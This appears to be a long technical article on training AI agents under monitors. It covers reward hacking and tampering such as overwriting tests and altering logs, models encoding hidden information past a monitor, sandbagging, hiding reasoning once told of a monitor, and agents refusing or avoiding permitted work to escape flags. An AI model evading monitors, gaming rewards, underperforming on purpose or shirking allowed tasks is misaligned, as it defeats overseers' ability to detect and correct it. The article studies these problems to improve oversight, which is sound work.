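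If the training update happens before the review, the agent first learns from the task reward alone. The reviewer's verdict then affects the agent only if the trainers act on it. They can correct the reward in a stored record, which helps if an off-policy learner will use that record again. They can make a corrective update, but it won't exactly reverse the original one because the policy has changed since. They can also return to a copy of the model saved before the bad update, which removes the effect completely but discards everything else the model has learned since.

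The REINFORCE and GRPO updates have no term for how long a review takes. Both use the recorded reward, regardless of when it was entered. The discount factor counts steps in the task, not days of review, so a penalty attached to the flagged action keeps its full size. It would shrink only if the trainers entered it as a later event in the same rollout. With γ = 0.99, a penalty entered 100 steps after the action counts for 37% of its size.

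Delaying a review changes the agent's incentive in only three ways. It can improve detection, give the agent time to influence the review, and make the verdict arrive too late for the training update. No published experiment appears to have varied the delay while holding fixed the reviewer's accuracy, the penalty and the share of verdicts used in training, so the evidence on timing comes from the update rules and from experiments that also changed other things.

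### The coding example with a slower, better review

Suppose a slower review in the coding task flags 2% of honest attempts, 95% of open shortcuts and 70% of disguised ones. The quick monitor flags 5%, 90% and 20% respectively. A flagged attempt earns −1 instead of its task reward.

| Behaviour | Quick monitor, before the update | Slower review, before the update | Slower review, after the update |
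|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Open shortcut | −0.80 | −0.90 | 1.00 |
| Disguised shortcut | 0.52 | −0.43 | 0.90 |

When the slower review happens before the update, honest work earns the most by a wide margin, mainly because the reviewer catches far more disguised shortcuts. If the same verdicts arrive after the update and nobody acts on them, the agent gets the same rewards as an unmonitored one, and training favours the open shortcut.

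Trainers may not have time to review everything before each update. If they review a random share c of the attempts and leave the other rewards unchanged, the averages are

honest 0.40 − 0.03c, open 1.00 − 1.90c, disguised 0.90 − 1.33c.

Honest work earns the highest reward once the review rate, c, exceeds about 38%. With a penalty of 5, reviewing about 12% of rollouts is enough, and the reviewer's low false positive rate means honest attempts are rarely penalized. A slow reviewer can therefore deter cheating without delaying every rollout.

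The sample has to be random, though. If the training software uses whichever verdicts are ready in time, cheats that take longer to review will be penalised less often, and training would then favour them. Dropping the unreviewed attempts instead would turn the scheme into screening, with the weaknesses described earlier.

### A verdict that came after the update

In July 2026, OpenAI agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved grading code. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents also tried to tamper with logs to make a scorer accept their cheating. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI then reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible. OpenAI used a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, after improving the monitor's recall with what it learned from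 the investigation.

The review found that complex cheating became more common during one of the model's training runs. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected system settings and probed the limits of their tools. One agent, told to recreate a software package, exploited a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its answer and received a high reward. Training had reinforced this kind of behaviour, and OpenAI believes this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later.

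Hindsight improved detection, but the verdicts came too late to affect those updates. OpenAI has since required monitoring of the reasoning in all training with tools for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so stopping is the default while a verdict is uncertain. OpenAI did not repeat the run with earlier verdicts, so the case doesn't show how much cheating they would have prevented.

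### One verdict for a long rollout

A late review often produces a single verdict on a whole attempt, which may contain dozens of actions. If a reviewer finds cheating in one of the six passing answers from the earlier group of 16 and changes that answer's reward to −1, its advantage under GRPO falls from +1.29 to −2.24. The update then discourages every command in that attempt equally, not only the one that overwrote the tests.

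Penalising a whole attempt because the agent cheated also penalises the harmless commands in it. If those commands also earn credit in many good attempts, much of this error averages out over a long training run. Less of it averages out for a legitimate command that the agent uses mostly when it cheats, such as listing the test files. If a reviewer identifies the bad command, the trainers can penalise it more precisely. But they should not automatically exempt every other command, because some may have helped set up the cheat.

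The link between an action and its result can also be hard to see. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) gives examples from running a business. When a shop runs out of stock, its sales log does not record the customers who left with nothing. A customer who receives a short delivery may order less, but only weeks later. In both cases, the agent's earlier decisions affect the evidence that it or a reviewer later sees.

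*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) introduces SCALE, which uses a learned predictor to assign credit to individual steps. The predictor estimates from each partial rollout whether the task will succeed, and SCALE gives less weight to predictions it estimates to be unreliable. On five agent benchmarks, the method raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points.

The same idea could apply to late flags. If the predicted chance of a flag rose from 10% to 90% at the command that overwrote the tests, most of the penalty would go to that command. However, SCALE was built to predict task success. A flag predictor would also act as another monitor during training, so the agent could learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes even if the final reviewer made none.

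### Influencing the review

An agent may be able to change what the reviewer sees after it acts but before it is judged. Suppose the coding agent can overwrite the tests and then alter its log, which lowers the chance of a flag from 95% to 20%. The average reward for cheating rises from −0.90 to 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, compared with 0.37 for honest work. Cheating and altering the log earns more than honest work whenever the flag rate falls below about 31%. The slow review's accuracy on untouched logs would then be a poor measure of how well it deters cheating.

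Judging each action before it runs prevents that action from corrupting its own verdict, though an earlier action could still have corrupted it. Keeping the log where the agent cannot write to it also helps, but the agent may still influence what goes into it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two forms of reward tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the rule that turns information into a reward, including by changing the rule's code or the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with the input if it leaves the rule alone but makes the information inaccurate. For example, a self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

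For an agent under review, changing the reviewer's instructions would be tampering with the reward function, and altering the log would be tampering with that function's input. Finding behaviour that an intact reward function scores too highly is not tampering in either sense.

Everitt and colleagues analyse the incentives with causal diagrams, in which arrows lead from the agent's actions through the state of the world to its rewards. The agent can gain from influencing part of the diagram only if that part lies on a path from an action to a reward. The absence of such a path therefore rules out an incentive to tamper, but a path does not prove that the incentive exists.

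The main example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. A user standing in the grid will correct the reward function if the agent comes past, much as a reviewer might after an action is taken. The agent can walk around the user, or change the reward function itself by stepping on certain squares.

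| How the agent evaluates its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the rewards it will observe | Changes the function to pay for both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| By the current function, taking later changes into account | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By the current function, ignoring later changes | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction |

The first agent maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ the reward function at time t. The other two maximise Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where Θₖ is the reward function at time k, when they choose an action. Changing a later reward function doesn't directly raise this total. But the second agent expects that its future self would follow the corrected function and bring in fewer rocks, so it still has a reason to prevent the correction.

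The third agent plans as if it would keep its current goal. This is the idea behind safe interruptibility, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may behave this way naturally. Their guarantee requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in use.

A different solution is to make the agent uncertain about the intended reward and have it learn about that reward from the user, while ensuring that its actions cannot change what it should expect to conclude. This agent has a reason to visit the user, but it might also seek information in unwelcome ways, such as by interrogating the user.

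Protecting the input requires other methods. In a variant of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera. A reward function that uses only the latest image would reward the agent for these pictures, but one that uses the whole history of actions and observations could detect that the agent put them there. Everitt and colleagues also consider basing the reward on the agent's beliefs, which works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. The example is a reason for a late reviewer to keep the full record, not only the final state.

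These results describe ideal agents, and most of the methods still needed practical algorithms. The results also leave open how to specify a good reward.

### Approving an action that does not run

Decoupled approval, mentioned earlier as a way to credit an action that never runs, is a practical method for a reviewer whose scores the agent can corrupt. In state s, let a be the action the agent executes and k the independently drawn action that the reviewer scores. The score reflects how good the reviewer thinks k would be in the long run, so training uses no later rewards. The policy-gradient version is

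θ ← θ + α d ∇ log π(k | s),

where α is the step size and d is the score that arrives. If the executed action has corrupted the score, d equals the true approval δ(s, k) plus an error c.

Because a and k are independent, the error adds E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)] to the average update. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so the error makes learning noisier but does not change its average direction.

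For example, suppose honest work has a true approval of 1, while tampering has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives. Training on the executed action would credit honest work with 1 and tampering with 10. If the agent instead uses decoupled approval and tampers 10% of the time, the tampering adds an average of 1 to the score of every queried action. Honest work then scores 2 and tampering scores 1, which preserves the true one-point difference between them.

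*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback the agent received, so the agent could change it by moving the blocks. A neural network stood in for the human reviewer. It was trained with rewards that the agent could not affect and was not designed to penalise tampering.

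| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the executed action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
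| Rewards that the agent could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with approval of single actions. Agents trained on approval no longer went looking for the blocks, but still moved any they came across. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering. The policy-gradient version tampered no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering.

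The detector's failure shows that a reviewer can do well when tested in advance and still miss tampering by an agent that trains against it. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The method lets a reviewer answer queries while the agent keeps working, so it suits slow reviews. But the proof assumes that tampering changes the score for every query equally. An action that raises the score only for queries about itself would break the guarantee. The reviewer must also judge actions that never ran, without seeing their results. This is manageable for a choice between a few movements, but much harder for a command whose output determines what a coding agent should do next. The experiment averaged only two runs per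 method and used about 100 million steps in most cases, far more than people could review.

### Tampering and cheating by language models

In an early test with language models, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) trained models on a series of tasks whose rewards were increasingly easy to abuse. The models then occasionally rewrote their own reward function, although they had not been trained to do that. The researchers designed the tasks to encourage this progression, so the result shows that it can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary training.

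*EvilGenie* (2025) later tested commercial coding agents from three companies and found reward hacking in all of them, even on problems with unambiguous instructions, though it was far more common on ambiguous ones. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, newer and more capable models hacked less. These tests covered finished models and did not show how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's 2026 review did find multi-step reward hacking emerging during training.

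### Judging each step without its outcome

A cheat that takes several steps is worthwhile because ordinary training gives early actions credit for later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected later rewards,

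while MONA favours the action with the highest

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is a reviewer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what follows. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look useful to the reviewer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. MONA used the same scores but credited the tests only with their own score, not the program's. The model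 trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the second setting, the model made a loan decision. It first rewrote an application, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The model then decided using only the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality predict the correct answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

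With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and its decisions changed when the researchers changed only the nationality. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information. Both models received almost no penalties from the monitor, so no one could tell them apart by the flag rate.

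The hidden signals are weak evidence that the monitor's penalty taught the model to hide information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still hid the information, probably because it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The result does show that a monitor can miss a cheat spread over two steps.

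The third setting was a grid where an agent could earn extra reward by blocking a camera with one box and pushing both boxes into a hole. Agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera, but an agent that planned only one step ahead did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) also reports no hacking under MONA in this grid.

The protection depends on the evidence the reviewer uses. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the reviewer's forecast with the result of a trial run, in which a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The model again learned to signal nationality in the summary, because the frozen copy responded to the signal. Training on each step separately did not prevent this once approval depended on the outcome.

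Outcomes can reveal that a pleasing answer was bad advice, which is why Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed showing reviewers simulated outcomes. But if better outcomes get more approval, the agent has a reason to shape the outcome in ways the reviewer doesn't understand. A MONA reviewer can still take a long time to judge an action, and even commission a research project, as long as the verdict doesn't depend on what happened after the action.

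MONA does not prevent a cheat that fits into one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that stored the expected answers to its tests. MONA also offers no protection against shortcuts when a coding agent submits a complete solution in one answer, as in the running example. Trainers therefore have to choose steps that are small enough to judge but large enough for the judgement to make sense.

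Almost by definition, an agent trained with MONA earns less measured reward than one trained the ordinary way. MONA can also prevent the agent from learning good strategies that the reviewer does not recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. Giving actions credit for rewards that come a few steps later recovers some performance but brings back some of the incentive to cheat.

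In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that current systems probably did not need MONA and recommended trying better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. In 2026, OpenAI found multi-step cheating in its own training, which strengthens the case for using MONA on such tasks. However, the published tests of MONA with language models involved only two steps.

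## Testing whether the agent learned the task or the monitor

In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, the flag rate did not distinguish the model that hid the applicant's nationality from the one that ignored it. To find out what an agent has learned, researchers have to measure its bad actions separately from the monitor's verdicts.

### Why a falling flag rate is ambiguous

Let v be the share of attempts that contain a real violation, r the monitor's recall and f its false positive rate. The flag rate is then

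v r + (1 − v) f.

Suppose the monitor raises no false alarms. At first, half of all attempts contain a violation and the monitor catches all of them, so it flags 50% of attempts. If the flag rate later drops to 10%, there are at least two possible explanations.

| | At the start | Later, if the agent learned to behave | Later, if it learned to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a violation | 50% | 10% | 50% |
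| Recall | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Flag rate | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Violations among unflagged attempts | 0% | 0% | 44% |

A reviewer can tell the two cases apart by checking unflagged attempts. If the agent has learned to evade the monitor, a reviewer who checks 20 of them at random should find about nine violations, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 100,000. Reviewing the flagged attempts would not help, because every flag is correct in both cases.

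Anwar and Bakker trained a small language model to pass the visible tests on programming problems while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They used hidden tests to identify which answers were hacks. The monitor flagged only 1.4% of the hacks and 2.9% of the other answers, so its overall flag rate had to be between those two figures whatever share of the answers were hacks.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor, and a monitor with half the recall would produce the same drop even if behaviour had not changed. The flag count alone would not establish that Astra is better aligned, but OpenAI has other evidence,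 including tests of whether it respects security boundaries.

### What to compare

Trainers need to compare the agent with the policy as it was before training and with a policy trained on the same task without a monitor, in a sandbox where violations do no damage. Without the second comparison, nobody can tell reliance from indifference. The four outcomes produce different patterns across these comparisons.

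| What the agent learned | Violations it proposes with the monitor on | Violations with the monitor off | Recall during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Few | Few | Steady |
| Evasion | Many, mostly unflagged | Many | Falls, or was low for these violations from the start |
| Reliance | Often many, mostly flagged | More than the agent trained without a monitor | Steady |
| Indifference | Many, mostly flagged | About as many as the agent trained without a monitor | Steady |

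A real agent can show indifference on one kind of violation and evasion on another, so it helps to fill in the table separately for each kind.

### Count what the agent proposes

The first test needs only a log that records, for every step, the proposed action, the executed action, the monitor's verdict and the text the agent received in return. If executed violations fall to almost zero while proposed violations stay level, the monitor is preventing the harm, and the agent has learned to rely on the monitor or to be indifferent.

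A count of violations should include those that fail or turn out to be unnecessary. Wong and colleagues sorted coding answers into five categories, including one for answers that tried to overwrite the tests and failed, and another for answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem. Counting only successful cheats would have missed both kinds, even though they show that the agent has a habit of trying to overwrite the tests.

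Retries can distort the rate, because an agent that receives a refusal may propose ten variants of one command in a single attempt. Trainers should therefore report the share of attempts with at least one violation as well as the total number of proposals. A rate of zero can also mislead if the sample is small. If 300 attempts contain no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent proposed catastrophes at about that rate, once in a hundred episodes, after it had mastered the game. The test's biggest weakness is that someone has to recognise the violations. If trainers count an action as a violation only when the monitor flags it, the test reproduces the flag rate.

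### Run the same policy with the monitor off

In the second test, trainers freeze the policy and run it in a sandbox on the same tasks, with and without the monitor's interventions. The monitor can record verdicts in both cases. An increase in violations when the interventions stop is a bad sign. If the policy also does worse than the comparison agent, which never had a monitor, it has learned to rely on the monitor, as Yang and colleagues' robots did after training with only a filter.

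The agent must still be able to cheat during this test. Wong and colleagues removed the flaw in the reward when they measured coding skill, so that measurement shows how well a model can do the task but not whether it would cheat. When they measured cheating, they kept the flaw but renamed the test function, drawing the new name from eleven alternatives. To exploit the flaw, a model then had to find the function's name in the prompt instead of relying on a memorised name.

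An agent may do well with the monitor off because it has noticed the test. It may also fail only because it has never practised recovering from its mistakes. Such a failure still counts as reliance on the monitor, but the remedy is more practice, which a larger penalty would not provide.

### Use other monitors and check a sample by hand

The clearest evidence of evasion comes from checking the attempts that the training monitor passed. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 attempts and the monitor flags 100, all correctly. Reviewers check a random 50 of the other 900 and find violations in 22. That suggests the monitor missed about 396 violations and caught 100 of about 496, a recall of about 20%. The sample needs to be random because reviewers who pick suspicious-looking attempts will overestimate the number of misses, and those who check only flagged attempts will find none.

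Other monitors cost less than reviewers and can score every attempt. If they flag far more than the training monitor does, the agent has probably adapted to that monitor. If they agree with it, that is weaker evidence that the agent learned the task, because the judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training lost accuracy along with the judge used in training. A benchmark with known answers can help trainers choose monitors. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) scores 22 language models as monitors by the share of misbehaviour they miss and the share of harmless behaviour they flag, and finds them substantially less reliable than realistic deployment would require. However, its examples are fixed, so it doesn't test monitors on the new ones an agent produces during training.

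The reference labels also contain errors. For the medical task, Wong and colleagues used a language model to decide whether an answer agreed with the physician's. People who did not see the model's labels agreed with 96% of a sample of 50 (95% confidence interval 86.5% to 98.9%). For facts in the biographies, agreement was 88.5%. Labels this accurate are good enough to detect a fall in cheating from 80% of answers to 20%, but not from 2% to 1%, because the labelling errors would outnumber the violations.

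### Track recall throughout training

Wong and colleagues' biography probe had much lower recall during training than before it, so trainers have to measure recall repeatedly. It is useful to measure it on both a fixed set of known violations and the violations that reviewers or hidden tests find in the agent's latest attempts.

A judge that reads only text gives the same verdicts on the fixed set throughout training, apart from any randomness, so only fresh violations can show that the agent has learned to get past it. If the monitor is a probe that reads the agent's own activations, falling recall on the fixed set suggests representation evasion, while a fall only on fresh violations suggests semantic evasion.

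These measurements become less precise as the agent improves and commits fewer violations. When an evaluation finds only five, one more miss lowers estimated recall by 20 percentage points. OpenAI does not report results for tests of this type with fewer than three positive cases. Trainers can get more data by adding known violations from the agent trained without a monitor, but that agent had no reason to hide them. A monitor can have high recall on these violations and low recall on those of an agent that has learned to evade it.

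### Check whether the agent still does the work

An agent that does nothing passes every test described so far. Trainers should therefore also track an agent's success rate on honest work, the length of its answers, the share that are empty, and how often it refuses requests or asks questions. If its success rate on honest work falls below the starting policy's, that is a bad sign even if violations have disappeared.

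Evaluators need to compare how often the agent refuses or asks questions on different types of task. On plainly allowed requests, an increase in either suggests that the agent has learned to avoid the monitor by avoiding the work, as Cursor's Composer began to do. On ambiguous requests, more questions may be an improvement. OpenAI plots how safely a model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones, which shows whether one improved while the other got worse.

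The same check applies to agents that can report their own misconduct. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models a tool for calling a monitor. When using it was optional, they made on average about 16% as many reports as their misbehaviour warranted. Ordering them to use the tool raised this to 87%, and rewarding them for using it raised the figure to 147%. At 147%, many reports must have been unwarranted. Even an average near 100% could combine missed cases with false reports, so each report has to be matched to what the model did. When models could choose between monitors, most chose the most lenient one.

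### Measuring whether a model stays monitorable

A monitor's recall can fall because an agent's reasoning has become less informative, even when nobody trained the agent against a monitor. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can infer what a model did from the available evidence, which is usually the model's written reasoning.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes testing whether a person can follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains the steps needed to reach the answer. Anwar and Bakker had a language model rate both properties from 0 to 4 and took the geometric mean. They then trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to reason more briefly. On a set of hard science questions, its score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 updates and to 3.48 after 200. Because this training had no monitor to evade, a similar decline in a monitored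 run should be compared with an unmonitored run before it is attributed to the monitor. The test assumes that the model is not trying to mislead the rater, so it works better as an early warning than as a safety check.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a broader set of tests for *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, describe its three types:

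- Intervention tests change the input, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions and ask whether the monitor can find one of them in the reasoning behind a correct answer.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether the monitor can detect something that a separate check has established, such as cheating on a coding task that is impossible to solve honestly.

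The main score, called g-mean², multiplies the monitor's recall by the share of negative cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. The outcome-property tests bear most directly on whether an agent has learned to evade the monitor, because they compare the monitor's output with a record of actual misbehaviour.

Intervention tests are harder to score because nobody can tell which individual answers the intervention caused. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. The hint then caused at least (0.80 − 0.20)/0.80, or 75%, of those answers given with the hint. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 60% of all those answers, the standard method gives a recall of 0.60/0.75 = 80%, which assumes that every report fell on an answer the hint caused. Fu and colleagues prove that the 80% is only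 an upper bound. The lower bound is (0.60 + 0.75 − 1)/0.75, or about 47%.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds for recall can change a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained three models to explain how such changes to the input affected their answers. On one task, a small model's score rose by 12 points with the upper bound and fell by 6 with the lower. Most results improved on both bounds, and the researchers tested the models with different monitors from the judge they used in reinforcement learning. However, that judge gave its highest reward when a model followed the added instruction and said so, even if the instruction asked for a deceptive answer. A model trained this way could become both easier to monitor and more willing to deceive, so trainers have to report the two properties separately.

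OpenAI once described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but its results for Astra are less favourable. OpenAI tested Astra with monitors that saw only its reasoning, only its actions and final outputs, or everything. Astra was harder to monitor from its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because it wrote less and left out evidence the monitor needed. It was also generally harder to monitor from the full record. Monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did better on Astra than on Sol, but in one sabotage test their score rose because Astra hid stolen figures less skilfully. OpenAI did not find that Astra was less intent on hiding them.

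### Agents that know they are watched

Turning off a monitor shows how an agent behaves without interventions only if the agent's behavior doesn't also depend on whether it believes someone is watching. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists as an open question whether models become harder to monitor when they know about the monitor.

OpenAI researchers told Astra to attack a planted target in an isolated environment, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. They then added a single message saying that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to avoid it. The monitor caught a substantially smaller share of the successful attacks. Astra wrote far less reasoning, and at the highest effort settings it carried out some successful attacks without writing any. A monitor that also saw its actions still caught every attack.

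The effect of mentioning the monitor depended on the task. In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. Mentioning the monitor left recall, the share of deliberately wrong answers the monitor caught, about the same. When the prompt told Astra to avoid detection, recall fell below 11%, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These models were following instructions to misbehave, so the results measure what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. The exception is the drop in recall in the earlier experiment, where the prompt mentioned the monitor but didn't ask Astra to evade it.

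Models may also recognise a test without being told. Anthropic withheld full results from three extreme test scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected it to be aware of this even when it did not write it down (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic found significantly more written awareness of testing in its later Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo Research found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

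A model's written remarks are an incomplete measure of its awareness of being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this awareness in models' activations as well as their text, and the two did not always match. In the open Olmo models, awareness was present before any fine-tuning, grew during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed stable. Trainers therefore need a measurement from before monitored training began to tell whether the monitor made an agent more alert to tests.

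The remedy is to vary the monitor and the message separately. The frozen policy runs with the monitor on and off, and in each case the prompt either mentions monitoring or omits it. If violations depend on the message and not on the monitor, the agent has learned to behave when it expects to be watched, and a test that always announces the monitor would miss this. The message can also make the agent react to having an audience, not just to being monitored. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) helps separate these reactions by including a condition in which researchers will read the session but are not monitoring it.

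### An experiment that separates the three causes

These tests show what an agent learned, but not which part of an intervention caused the learning. A refusal usually stops the action, lowers the reward and informs the agent together. To separate these effects, an experiment would independently vary whether the action is stopped, whether the reward is lowered and whether the agent is informed, while keeping the task, starting policy and monitor the same. Testing every combination would require eight conditions.

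| Flagged action | Penalty | Notice to the agent | Closest familiar method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | No | No | Training without a monitor |
| Runs | Yes | No | A penalty on finished answers |
| Runs | No | Yes | A warning |
| Runs | Yes | Yes | A warning with a penalty |
| Replaced | No | No | A silent edit |
| Replaced | Yes | No | The lava grid |
| Replaced | No | Yes | A coding agent's refusal message |
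| Replaced | Yes | Yes | A refusal with a penalty |

The only information in the notice should be that a monitor flagged the command. That is true whether or not the command ran, so the wording can be the same in every condition. The attempt should also continue after every flag, since ending it would add a fourth difference. The record should always credit the proposed action. Each policy would then go through the same evaluations without the monitor, scored with hidden tests instead of the monitor's verdicts.

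Existing studies cover parts of this table. Krasowski and colleagues varied the replacement action and the penalty, but their simulated machines received no messages. Saunders and colleagues compared a penalty alone with a penalty and a block. Wong and colleagues varied how the monitor's verdict entered training, after the model had finished its answer. OpenAI varied what Astra was told, but only after training. None varied all three during training.

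The main practical difficulty is doing enough training runs to compare interventions. Suppose four of ten runs end in cheating under one intervention and eight of ten under another. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.17, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time if the interventions were equally effective. If the true rates are 40% and 80%, an experiment with ten runs per condition has only about a one in four chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 28 runs per condition.

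Each run can help test every factor. With seven runs in each of the eight conditions, or 56 in total, testing a single factor compares 28 runs with the other 28. Wong and colleagues needed 8 to 12 GPU-hours per run, so the whole experiment would take about 450 to 670 GPU-hours, and more for tasks with many steps. Pooling the runs assumes that each factor has a similar effect in every condition, which is doubtful here. A notice may matter much more when cheating is penalized than when it isn't. Comparing individual conditions with the same precision would take 28 runs in each of the eight, or 224 in total, four times as many.

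More attempts per run would not solve the problem, because a policy that discovers a cheat often keeps using it for the rest of the run. Even a thousand attempts from one run are therefore weak evidence of what the next run will do. The experimenters would also need a pilot study to find a difficulty and a penalty at which some runs cheat and others do not. If all eight conditions ended in cheating, the experiment could not show how the three factors affect it.
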